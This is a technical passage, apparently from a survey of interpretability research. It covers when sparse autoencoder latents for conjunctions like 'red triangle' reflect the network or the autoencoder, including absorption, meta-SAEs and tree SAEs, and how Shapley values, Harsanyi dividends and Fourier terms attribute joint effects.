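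When the two features in an input always had equal strength, the SAEs learned mostly pairs, whatever the learning rate and sparsity penalty. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings had any latent for an individual feature. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more cleanly. Till's similarity penalty did not help, because the four diagonal directions are as far apart as the four original ones.

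A commenter named Lawrence replied that in the first dataset the pairs *were* the true features. Because the strengths were always equal, every activation vector lay on a diagonal of a square, and no input varied in colour strength or shape strength alone. Evan Anders agreed that the data's actual features "are not the ones that I wanted them to be" and that the SAE was therefore not really learning composed features. Anders also came to doubt that two sets of exclusive features were the best way to study the problem. Another commenter, Ali, pointed out that infinitely many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and that nothing in the SAE's training data identifies the pair the experimenters chose.

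The second dataset is harder to dismiss in this way because its points fill the whole square. The L1 penalty is a better explanation for why the SAEs learned the diagonals than Lawrence's, which was that these are the square's principal directions. A uniformly filled square varies equally in every direction. Rebuilding an input with strengths a and b incurs a penalty of a + b with latents for single features, and √2 times the larger strength with the four diagonal latents. If both strengths are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the diagonal latents have a slightly lower average penalty, 0.94 compared with 1.

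Finally, Anders and colleagues gave 75% of the inputs only one feature. More SAEs then learned the individual features, but the tendency to learn pairs largely persisted. The penalty no longer explains the pairs, because if the network still arranges the features in the same way, the average penalty is about 0.63 for single-feature latents and 0.77 for diagonal ones. The remaining pairs were probably failures of training. Till had commented that very few of the SAEs in the first experiment came close to the best solution for their own loss, perhaps because such tiny models get stuck easily.

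The experiment shows that SAEs can learn pairs, but it is weak evidence about how often they do in large models. Two sets of two features have four pairs and four individual features, so an SAE needs four latents to represent either. Five colours and three shapes have fifteen pairs but only eight individual features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover individual features in larger sets, where each pair is rare. A commenter mentioned an earlier experiment by Lee Sharkey and others, with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings recovered the original features perfectly.

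### Splitting and absorption

Composed latents also arise when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and switching off its general "starts with S" latent whenever "short" appears. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this *feature absorption*.

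They first produced the effect in a toy model with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, as "short" occurs only alongside "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing when feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The other two latents did not change.

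Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Let δ be the share of the general feature's direction that the specific latent takes over, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the general latent has activation 1 − δ and the specific latent has activation 1, for a total penalty of 2 − δ. Reconstruction is perfect for any δ. In the toy model, both features are present on 5% of inputs and the general feature appears alone on 20%, so full absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof omits the usual rule that directions have length one. With that rule, the specific latent needs an activation of 1.41, and the average falls only to 0.27.

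In an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found a latent that detected words starting with S fairly well but did not fire on "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When they removed that component, the "short" latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

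This is strong evidence that a latent's firing pattern can include a condition that comes from the SAE. The main latent fires on words that fit "starts with S and is not 'short'". That is a conjunction, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the network treats "short" as an exception. Absorption might also explain why some latents switched off when Bolik and colleagues added an adjective to a noun. A latent for "shovel" could stay off for "yellow shovel" because a more specific latent has absorbed its direction.

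Absorption can also occur without a strict hierarchy. In another toy test, feature 0 was present 95% of the time that feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 still fired when both were present, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1. The interaction contrast of this latent would be negative, even though the underlying features add.

Ordinary splitting is less harmful. Chanin and colleagues also found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Each has a clear meaning, and together they cover the letter. Their labels are also conjunctions, "starts with L and is lowercase" and "starts with L and is a capital", but we can't tell from the split whether the network treats the two cases differently or the SAE just had spare latents.

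### Comparing large and small dictionaries

If wide SAEs combine features that narrow ones keep separate, we should be able to match their latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Their method, *stitching*, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represents that information and now counts it twice. They call such a latent a *reconstruction latent* and can swap it in for the similar latents in the smaller SAE.

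The larger SAEs had both novel and reconstruction latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had a novel latent for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had no similar latent. Some reconstruction latents closely matched several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would match both "blue" and "square". These matches are expected if wider SAEs build composed latents, but the novel latents show that widening an SAE does more than recombine what a smaller one already has.

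Leask and colleagues then trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents. They used 49,152 directions and a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. To test such breakdowns, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it which of five descriptions was the latent's. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

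So the directions clearly share structure, but this doesn't mean that the Einstein latent fires for the conjunction of those properties. Max Planck was a famous German physicist too, and a latent for Einstein should stay off for Planck. The meta-latents describe what the latent adds to the reconstruction, while the latent's encoder determines when it fires. A network might well activate "German" and "scientist" whenever it reads Einstein's name, in addition to something specific to Einstein. The sparsest way for the SAE to represent Einstein would then be a single latent that includes all of these.

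The meta-SAE also explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) caution in an earlier post on the same work, *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may break down further. They also warn that meta-latents need not be more basic than latents, because a meta-SAE has its own sparsity constraint and can learn common combinations of combinations. One commenter doubted that breaking down latents proves much, since someone might be able to train a smaller, less accurate meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary.

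Their best evidence that the components matter comes from editing. Replacing the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent made GPT-2 favour the answers for Paris when prompted for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency. By changing only some of the meta-latents, they got the model to favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency, while still placing it in Japan and Asia. But they found these edits by trying every combination of meta-latents for the two cities, and adding a meta-latent for the ending "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France, which makes little sense.

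Bussmann and colleagues use the example of a "red triangle" latent to distinguish monosemantic latents from *atomic* ones. The latent is monosemantic, because its inputs share a clear meaning, but it is not atomic, because it breaks down into red and triangle. Evidence that a latent has one meaning is therefore not evidence that it can't be broken down.

### What the loss allows

Recent theory helps identify which patterns come from the SAE. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that two latents with different directions cannot form a hierarchy in a dictionary that minimises the standard loss. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, moving some of the dog direction into the labrador latent lowers the penalty. Splitting and absorption both avoid such a hierarchy by making the latents mutually exclusive.

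This means that an ideal SAE cannot have one latent for all red things and another for red triangles, even if the network has a unit for each, because the second latent would fire only when the first does. It could instead have one latent for "red but not triangular" and another for "red triangle". A missing general latent, or one that doesn't fire on some of the cases it should cover, is therefore very weak evidence about the network.

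Dorrell also shows that, with enough latents, there is a best solution in which each input needs only one active latent, and inputs share a latent only if they lie on the same *ray*, a half-line starting from the SAE's offset. If the fifteen coloured shapes always have the same strength, they lie on fifteen rays, so this solution has a latent for every colour-shape pair even if the network uses a perfect parts code.

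Real SAEs seem to meet at least some of these conditions. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no pair that broke the rule on the kind of text used for training, but some pairs broke it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The theory describes ideal dictionaries, which particular encoders may not reach. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets them may still not be the best one.

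Limiting active latents too strictly causes a different kind of mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so two were active on average. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. One with an average of 1.8 mixed some of feature 0 into the latents for the other four, even though training started from the correct answer. When feature 0 tended *not* to occur with the others, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of it.

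These latents mix features rather than representing clean pairs. A latent for triangles with a little red mixed in might still fire for every triangle, but a label search could return "red AND triangle", as with the water unit that responded slightly more to blue water. Simply relaxing the limit on active latents would not solve this, because allowing too many also mixed features.

Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how many latents should be active. In a larger toy model with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited SAEs to five active latents. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing by reconstruction would mean rejecting the correct dictionary. They instead measured how far typical activation vectors extend along the directions of latents that should be inactive. Pure latents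 should give values near zero, and in the toy model the measure was lowest at the true number of active features. They concluded that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents.

### A phase boundary for families of features

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should replace several related latents with a single one. In their calculation, a parent feature such as fruit has direction v, and each child, such as apple, banana or pear, has direction v + αr. The direction r is specific to that child and orthogonal to v and to the other children's r, and α is the size of the specific part. If k children are present at once, the activation vector is kv plus the k specific parts.

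Suppose every active latent costs λ, whatever its activation. An SAE with a latent for each child rebuilds the vector exactly, at a cost of λk. An SAE with only the parent latent pays λ once but misses all k specific parts, which adds α²k to the error. The parent alone is cheaper when λ + α²k is less than λk, so the boundary is

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.5 when two children are present and about 0.31 when five are. With only one child present there is no boundary, because the child's latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as the parent's and reconstructs the input without error.

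*HiPACE* uses "absorption" to mean the switch to a single parent latent, in which the general latent replaces the specific ones. Chanin and colleagues use the word for nearly the reverse, where the specific "short" latent takes over the general direction and leaves a hole in the general latent. Zhang and colleagues recognise the difference and state that their boundary does not predict these holes.

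The same arithmetic applies more directly to composed latents, because each child latent in this model already combines the parent's direction with a specific part. A dictionary that separated the two would need k + 1 active latents, one for fruit and one for each specific part. It would rebuild the vector exactly, but its penalty would be λ(k + 1), compared with λk for the composed latents. So separating the parts never gives a lower loss than a full set of composed latents, however small λ is.

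The boundary matched direct cost comparisons on artificial data to within 15% in all 30 cases, which mostly confirms the algebra. Trained SAEs switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 cases. The evidence from a language model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. The preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, when the researchers had predicted a negative one. They then developed a different measure, settled on it before testing new word families, and got correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. These results are encouraging, but the test uses family size in place of k, the number of children active at once, so it does not test the formula itself.

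### Hierarchical autoencoders

Ordinary SAEs cannot keep a general latent fully active beside a specific one, so some researchers have changed the design. *Matryoshka SAEs* train nested dictionaries, in which a small set of latents must reconstruct the activations on its own before later latents add detail. This encourages the first latents to be general. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning each latent a parent, so that a child can fire only when its parent does. Each level of the tree must also improve on the reconstruction from the levels above it.

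Cao and colleagues' second requirement is that both latents' directions align with the direction of a probe for the child's concept. They added it because firing together is not enough to make a meaningful parent and child. One latent with no clear meaning fired on about 20% of tokens, so often that many specific latents seemed to be its children. Another latent mostly detected times, such as "today" and "morning", but also fired whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did. It was only weakly active on the political words, and its direction had little to do with them.

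Tree SAEs found more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier designs and did about as well or better on measures of absorption and composition. They are useful for finding hierarchies that an ordinary SAE would hide. But they allow a child latent to fire only when its parent does, which makes every child a conjunction by design. If "red triangle" appears below "red", this rule guarantees that it never fires without "red", so that pattern isn't evidence about the network. The alignment of the two latents' directions is better evidence, because the network's activations help determine it.

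### Changing the width, sparsity and starting point

The simplest way to check whether a latent is composed is to train more SAEs of different widths. If "red triangle" appears only in wide dictionaries and narrower ones have "red" and "triangle", composition is a good explanation. Stitching makes the comparison more precise. If adding the red-triangle latent to the narrow SAE lowers the error, the latent contains information the narrow SAE misses. If adding it raises the error, but replacing "red" and "triangle" with it and similar latents works well, it probably repeats what they already represent.

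A latent that appears only in wide SAEs is not necessarily composed, however, because rare features also need a large dictionary. A latent for "make sure" would fail a test that required latents to appear at every width. A latent that appears at every width and sparsity may still be composed, since the penalty can favour the same combination throughout. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, but no setting that reliably removed it. Sparsity is worth checking on both sides of the value given by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's measure, since too few and too many active latents both cause mixing.

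Researchers can also retrain an SAE from different random starting weights, or *seeds*, and look for the same latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for several language models. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them across seeds. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs.

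A red-triangle latent that appears with only one of ten seeds is a poor basis for claims about the network's own variables, though it may still describe some inputs well. If it appears with all ten, that is good evidence that it isn't an accident of the starting weights. But it is almost no evidence against composition, because all ten SAEs were trained on the same data with the same penalty, which favors composed latents. In the toy experiment with independently varying strengths, SAEs almost always learned the same pairs because of the penalty.

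### Comparing with an untrained network

Another control is to train the same kind of SAE on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so the SAE's latents can reflect only the inputs, the network's architecture and the SAE itself. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that latents from random and trained language models scored similarly on automatic measures of interpretability.

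This is a serious problem for anyone who treats interpretable latents as evidence of what a network has learned. If 20% of latents get compound labels in both a trained network and a random one, that percentage is not evidence that the trained network learned conjunctions. A much higher percentage in the trained network would suggest that training accounts for some of these latents, but would not identify which ones.

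The random-weights control is less useful for deciding whether the SAE produced a particular conjunction. Neurons with random weights can also have nonzero interaction contrasts, so a conjunction that an SAE finds in a random network may really be there, even though the network wasn't trained to produce it. The control helps separate learned conjunctions from unlearned ones, but another test is needed to tell whether a conjunction comes from the network or the SAE.

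### Comparing the latent with the sum of its parts

One such test is the arithmetic Till proposed, which finds the weighted sum of the directions for red and triangle that is closest to the red-triangle latent's direction, then measures the difference. If there is no difference, the latent's direction contains nothing beyond those for red and triangle.

However, a close match doesn't rule out a separate direction for red triangles. Suppose the network has one, at right angles to the red and triangle directions and half as strong as each of them. The vector for a red triangle is then red + triangle + half of this extra direction. Its *cosine similarity* to red + triangle is √2/√2.25, or 0.94, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Many researchers would treat 0.94 as a match and miss the one component that might justify claiming that the network has a variable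 for red triangles.

The sum will also be wrong if the SAE's directions for the parts are wrong, for example because it has absorbed some of the red direction into other latents or mixed triangle into it. Getting the directions from labelled pictures of red things and triangles in many combinations is safer. Choosing the parts in advance also matters, because a search through thousands of latents will often find two whose sum looks similar to a third.

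A component that remains after subtracting the parts could be an unrelated feature that often accompanies red triangles in the data, such as "road", rather than a conjunction. If nothing remains, a later layer may still combine red and triangle into one quantity, because the comparison applies only to the layer that the SAE was trained on.

### Separating the parts in the network's own activations

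The most informative check does not need the latent's activation at all. It applies the interaction contrast to the network's whole activation vector, before the SAE's encoder has added a threshold:

(red triangle) − (red square) − (blue triangle) + (blue square)

In a parts code, this contrast is (red + triangle) − (red + square) − (blue + triangle) + (blue + square), which is zero. If the network adds an extra direction for red triangles, the contrast equals that direction. A researcher can then measure how much of the contrast lies along the latent's direction. If the latent has a contrast of 1 while the network's vector has a contrast of zero, the SAE's encoder produced the conjunction.

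A nonzero remainder is harder to interpret because many networks rescale their activation vectors between layers, which can leave a small remainder even when the features add. Repeating the calculation for other colours and shapes helps detect such effects. If the remainder for green circles is similar to the one for red triangles, it probably comes from a general effect and not from a feature for red triangles. Even a remainder specific to red triangles could be one of the many mixed responses that random weights produce, and the calculation does not show whether later layers use it.

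Retraining the SAE on data in which the parts occur separately more often also helps. In the toy model with varying strengths, single-feature latents give a lower loss than the diagonal ones once more than about 22% of inputs have only one feature. A composed latent should then tend to break up, although the experiment with 75% shows that training does not always find the solution with the lower loss. A latent that survives is a somewhat better candidate for a feature of the network.

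Some combinations do not allow this check. The word "short" always starts with S, so one of the four cases is missing and the contrast can't be calculated. A researcher can at best compare "short" with other words, some that start with S and some that are close in meaning, and test whether the general "starts with S" direction is present in the network's activations even when the SAE's latent for it is off. Chanin and colleagues' probe for "starts with S" did detect the S in words where the latent was off.

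## Attributing an effect to features jointly or separately

A network may have a genuine direction for red triangles and still give the same answer without it. To find out what affects the answer, researchers often remove parts of the input instead of examining the network's units. They record how the output changes and divide the change among the parts. *Feature attribution* methods score each part separately, while interaction methods also score groups of parts.

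### Shapley values and their blind spot

The best-known attribution score is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earn it together. For a network, the players are input features such as words or image patches, and v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. Every input position must still hold a value, so researchers replace the absent features with a *baseline*, such as a blank token or an average colour.

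Imagine putting the features back one at a time, in random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it goes back in. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, give this formula for feature i:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Two features, A and B, have only two orders, so

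φ(A) = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(B)]

Shapley values add up to the total change in the output, and features that play the same role get the same score. These are sensible properties, but they prevent the scores from revealing a conjunction:

| Output | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | φ(A) | φ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
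| ½A + ½B | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ |

In all three cases the output rises from 0 to 1 and the features are interchangeable, so each feature must get a score of ½. But predictions from these scores can be wrong when one feature is missing. With A alone, the predicted output is ½, which is right for the sum, too high for AND, and too low for OR.

In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) describe how attributing an effect to features separately could mislead a doctor. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin and attributes 1, 1 and 2 units to three test results. The doctor would expect a recommendation of 2 units without the third result, but the system might recommend 3. They prove that no method can always give an interpretable explanation that matches the output exactly and stays the same for every input. This is less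 surprising given that "interpretable" explanations here come from a more limited class of functions than the networks. If such an explanation matched a network everywhere, the network would itself belong to that class.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from language, a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", even though "fails" alone is not praise. But hiding "never" makes the model's score negative.

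### The Harsanyi dividend

To separate joint effects from individual ones, we can use the *Harsanyi dividend*, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in work on bargaining. For a set of features S, it is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. For one feature, this is v(A) − v(neither). For two, it is v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), the interaction contrast applied to the network's output. For larger sets, the dividend is what is left of the output after subtracting the baseline output and the dividends of all the smaller subsets.

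| Output | I(A) | I(B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| ½A + ½B | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The dividends differ across the three cases. The −1 for OR corrects for double counting, since either feature alone already brings the output to 1.

The Shapley value comes from splitting each dividend equally among the features in its set:

φ(i) = Σ I(S) / |S|, over all sets S that contain i

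Each feature gets ½ whether the function is AND (0 + ½), OR (1 − ½), or the sum (½ + 0), so this step loses the information about the conjunction.

The dividends of a set S and all its subsets, including the empty set, add up to exactly v(S). Ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so this method replaces 1,024 outputs with 1,024 dividends. The sum is exact for any outputs, including random numbers, so an exact match is no evidence about how a network works. The dividends become interesting if a few are large and the rest are close to zero.

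Like the interaction contrast for a unit, joint dividends depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the odds of "warning sign" start at 1 to 100, and red and triangle each multiply them by ten. On a log-odds scale, the effects add, so the joint dividend is zero. On a probability scale, the joint dividend is 0.33, because the probability is about 0.01 with neither feature, 0.09 with either one alone, and 0.50 with both. Most of the studies below that classify inputs use log odds.

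### Interactions as "symbolic concepts"

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has studied Harsanyi dividends extensively, and calls sets of features with large dividends "symbolic concepts". One of its early papers, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" together produce an effect that disappears if any of the three words is missing. Ren, Li and colleagues found that 10 to 100 interactions were usually enough to approximate a network's output on an input.

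They also tested the method where they knew the right answer. For a formula such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, with every x equal to 0 or 1, it found exactly the three products. This follows from the definition, since each product's dividend is its coefficient. A better test used two networks trained to reproduce formulas made of ANDs and ORs. The interactions found in these networks matched those in the formulas almost perfectly, with average intersection over union of 0.97 and 0.98. So the method works well when the network has learned a function made up of such terms.

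Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, address the objection that the dividends might be "just a mathematical transformation". They argue that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs and networks, and push the output in a consistent direction. Their networks classified tic-tac-toe positions, indoor locations from wifi signals, handwritten digits, faces with or without glasses, birds, and three-dimensional models of objects such as motorbikes.

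An interaction counted as salient if its size was more than 5% of the largest one for that input. Most inputs had about 20 to 80 salient interactions. To measure transfer between inputs, Li and Zhang raised the threshold to 10% and collected the most common interactions in each category. A list of 30 to 100 of these interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient interactions in an average input.

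They then compared networks trained for the same task. Between 50% and 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another, and the overlap was higher for the strongest interactions. Equally large sets of random interactions usually overlapped by less than 5%.

The last test measured how often an interaction pushed inputs from one category in the same direction. The average was usually above 0.8, but this measure cannot fall below 0.5, because it counts whichever direction is more common. An interaction that is salient in only one input always scores 1. Li and Zhang reduced this problem by giving frequent interactions more weight.

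Their most persuasive results come from networks that failed the tests. When they gave some training examples random labels or added noise to the inputs, the interactions transferred less well and became less consistent in direction. The dividends still added up to the output, so the arithmetic alone cannot explain why networks trained on clean data did better. In a third experiment, they coloured all the birds blue and the backgrounds red, and networks trained on these pictures relied much less on combinations of patches, presumably because colour was enough.

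These results are good evidence that the interactions reflect regularities in what the networks learned, but it is less clear whether the interactions are concepts. In the motorbike data, "light, front wheel and mid frame" usually raised the score for "motorbike", but "handle, front wheel and front frame" usually lowered it. The negative effect probably corrects for counting the parts' overlapping evidence more than once, as in the OR example, since it would be odd for a network to have a concept of three motorbike parts that counts against motorbikes.

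### Why most interactions are small

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that the number of large interactions is limited under three conditions:

- Sets of more than M features have no joint effect, where M is smaller than the total number of features.
- On average, the output rises, or at least does not fall, as more features are present.
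- The average output does not drop too sharply as features disappear. With m′ of m features left, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m, for some constant p.

The number of large interactions of each size then has an upper bound that grows roughly as a power of n, while the number of subsets grows as 2ⁿ. The bound is looser when positive and negative interactions nearly cancel. In three language models, p ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5.

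To check the result, Ren, Gao and colleagues chose ten words as features in each of 1,000 passages from a question-answering dataset, which gave 1,024 possible interactions per passage.

| Model | Average number of large interactions | Average upper bound | Passages meeting the second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 28.7 | 197.8 | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.5 | 293.2 | 84.5% |
| Aquila-7B | 30.1 | 184.2 | 87.5% |

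The number of large interactions varied a lot between passages. For OPT-1.3B, the standard deviation was 52, larger than the average. Passages that did not meet the second condition had more large interactions, about 43 to 80 on average, but still a small share of the 1,024.

Some functions break the rule. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of features are present and −1 otherwise. Every set then has a nonzero dividend, and the dividend for k features has size 2ᵏ. With ten features it reaches 1,024, although the output is always 1 or −1. An OR of ten features, which is 1 when at least one is present, also has 1,023 nonzero dividends, all of them 1 or −1, although the function is simple to describe.

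The proof does not refer to neurons or layers, so it applies to any system whose outputs meet the conditions. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) make this point about a newer version of the argument in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. Sparse interactions are therefore not evidence of a particular kind of internal representation. Ren, Gao and colleagues explicitly set "cognitive issues" aside and ask only whether a small set of patterns can account for the network's scores.

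The proof may also cover only part of the input. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) cautions that the interactions match the network's behaviour only for the selected features. If a researcher selects ten words from a 100-word passage, the other 90 stay in place throughout, and any conjunction between the selected words and one of those 90 looks like an effect of the selected words alone.

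### Later results from Zhang's group

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) replace the three conditions with two. The average output must rise as more features are present, and it must rise smoothly. The limit on the number of large interactions still depends on how much positive and negative effects cancel. They measured this amount in real networks but did not derive it.

They also fit OR terms alongside the AND terms. For ten features this gives about 2,048 possible terms for 1,024 outputs, so many combinations fit equally well. They choose the one with the smallest total effect size, allowing a small error. As with the L1 penalty in a sparse autoencoder, some of the resulting sparsity may come from the method itself. They found an average of 10.2 to 79.1 salient interactions, depending on the model, and the 100 largest reproduced the outputs almost perfectly (R² = 0.997). Running the same fit on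 shuffled outputs would help show how much of this sparsity is due to the networks.

The results most relevant to conjunctions separate interactions by the number of features involved. Zhang, Ren and Lou trained two copies of an image classifier on different halves of a dataset. Terms shared by both copies accounted for over 70% of the total effect of single features in one copy, but only about 33% for sets of six features. A single feature is not a conjunction, so many of the interactions that transfer best are irrelevant to conjunctions such as "red triangle". The pairs of models they compared also shared mostly interactions of one or two features.

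Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while fine-tuning language models on new data. In one example, "laws", "of" and "motion" together add 0.41 to the score for the next word being "acceleration". Fine-tuning mostly removed interactions that looked like noise, usually within the first 1,000 steps, and added few reliable ones. The removed interactions tended to involve many words, cancel each other out, and be absent from other models. By the group's own standards, many of the interactions the method finds in a language model are noise. A large dividend therefore justifies testing a combination further, but it would be premature to call the combination a concept.

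### Larger inputs and a different set of terms

Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so measuring the output for each one is easy, but a thousand features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Kang and colleagues made much longer inputs practical by searching only for large interactions, using methods from error-correcting codes. In one test, a model needed information from three of 128 sentences to answer a question. The strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences that human annotators had marked.

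Another example used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the people on the track. The model, GPT-4o mini, wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues' method found a negative interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. This explanation is better because it is specific enough to test. If it is right, rewriting the story with a runaway cart and a switch should improve the answer.

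The method doesn't use Harsanyi dividends directly, because they amplify noise. The dividend for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has independent random error, the error in the dividend is √1,024, or 32, times as large. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on dividends failed in practice for this reason.

They instead use *Fourier terms*, each of which adds a fixed amount when an even number of its features are present and subtracts it when the number is odd. Researchers can convert these terms into dividends afterwards, but a function may need many more terms in one description than in the other. A AND B has a single nonzero dividend but needs four Fourier terms: ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for A, −¼ for B, and ¼ for both. The odd-or-even function of ten features has 1,024 nonzero dividends but needs only one Fourier term.

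So whether a network's behaviour consists of a few simple pieces depends partly on which pieces the researcher starts with. This resembles Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue". Zhang, Ren and Lou accept that the interactions they use are not the only possible representation, and recommend them as a way to analyse a network.

The choice also affects what researchers find. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that large interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. When a set of features had one of the largest Fourier terms, the sets formed by removing one of its features usually did too. The models scored above 80% on their measure of this pattern, which they used to get equally accurate explanations with about a tenth as many model runs. A high score doesn't show that the smaller sets have effects of their own. A pure AND of two features scores 100%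 because each of the four subsets of those features has a Fourier term, even though neither feature has an effect alone.

Butler and colleagues say their method answers "what combinations of inputs matter?" They leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to research on its internal mechanisms.

### How the baseline changes the answer

All these calculations compare an input with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can turn an AND into something else. Suppose an output is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A "kept" feature has its value from the input the researcher wants to explain, and any other feature has its baseline value.

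| Input | Baseline | Neither kept | A kept | B kept | Both kept | I(A) | I(B) | I(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top row gives the usual result for AND. In the middle row, the input and the baseline are swapped, and the dividends become −1, −1 and 1, which is the pattern for OR with every sign reversed. This is correct, since setting either A or B to 0 switches the output off, and "off if either is 0" is the same rule as "on only if both are 1". But a researcher who saw only the dividends could easily conclude that the network computes an OR that suppresses the output.

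In the bottom row, B has the same value in the baseline as in the input, as when someone explains a red triangle by comparing it with a blue triangle. The explanation then attributes the whole effect to red and none of it to the conjunction.

An average baseline can also hide a conjunction, such as the unit ReLU(A + B − 1). If each feature is present in half of the data, its average value is ½. With both features at this baseline, the unit's activation is 0. Setting one of them to 1 gives ½, and setting both to 1 gives 1. The joint dividend is 1 − ½ − ½ + 0 = 0, the same as for a plain sum.

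This matters for the published results because the studies use different baselines. Li and Zhang used average values for tabular data and most photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. Kang and colleagues replaced words with a mask token. Ren, Li and colleagues adjusted the baseline values to make the interactions sparser. They limited the effect by keeping the adjusted values close to the averages, and acknowledged that the best choice of baseline is still an open problem. Even so, part of the sparsity they report comes from this adjustment rather than from the network.

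The safest approach is to publish the outputs along with the dividends and repeat the calculation with several realistic baselines. For a red triangle, the baselines could be the eight colour-shape combinations from the four-way test.

### From an interaction to a concept

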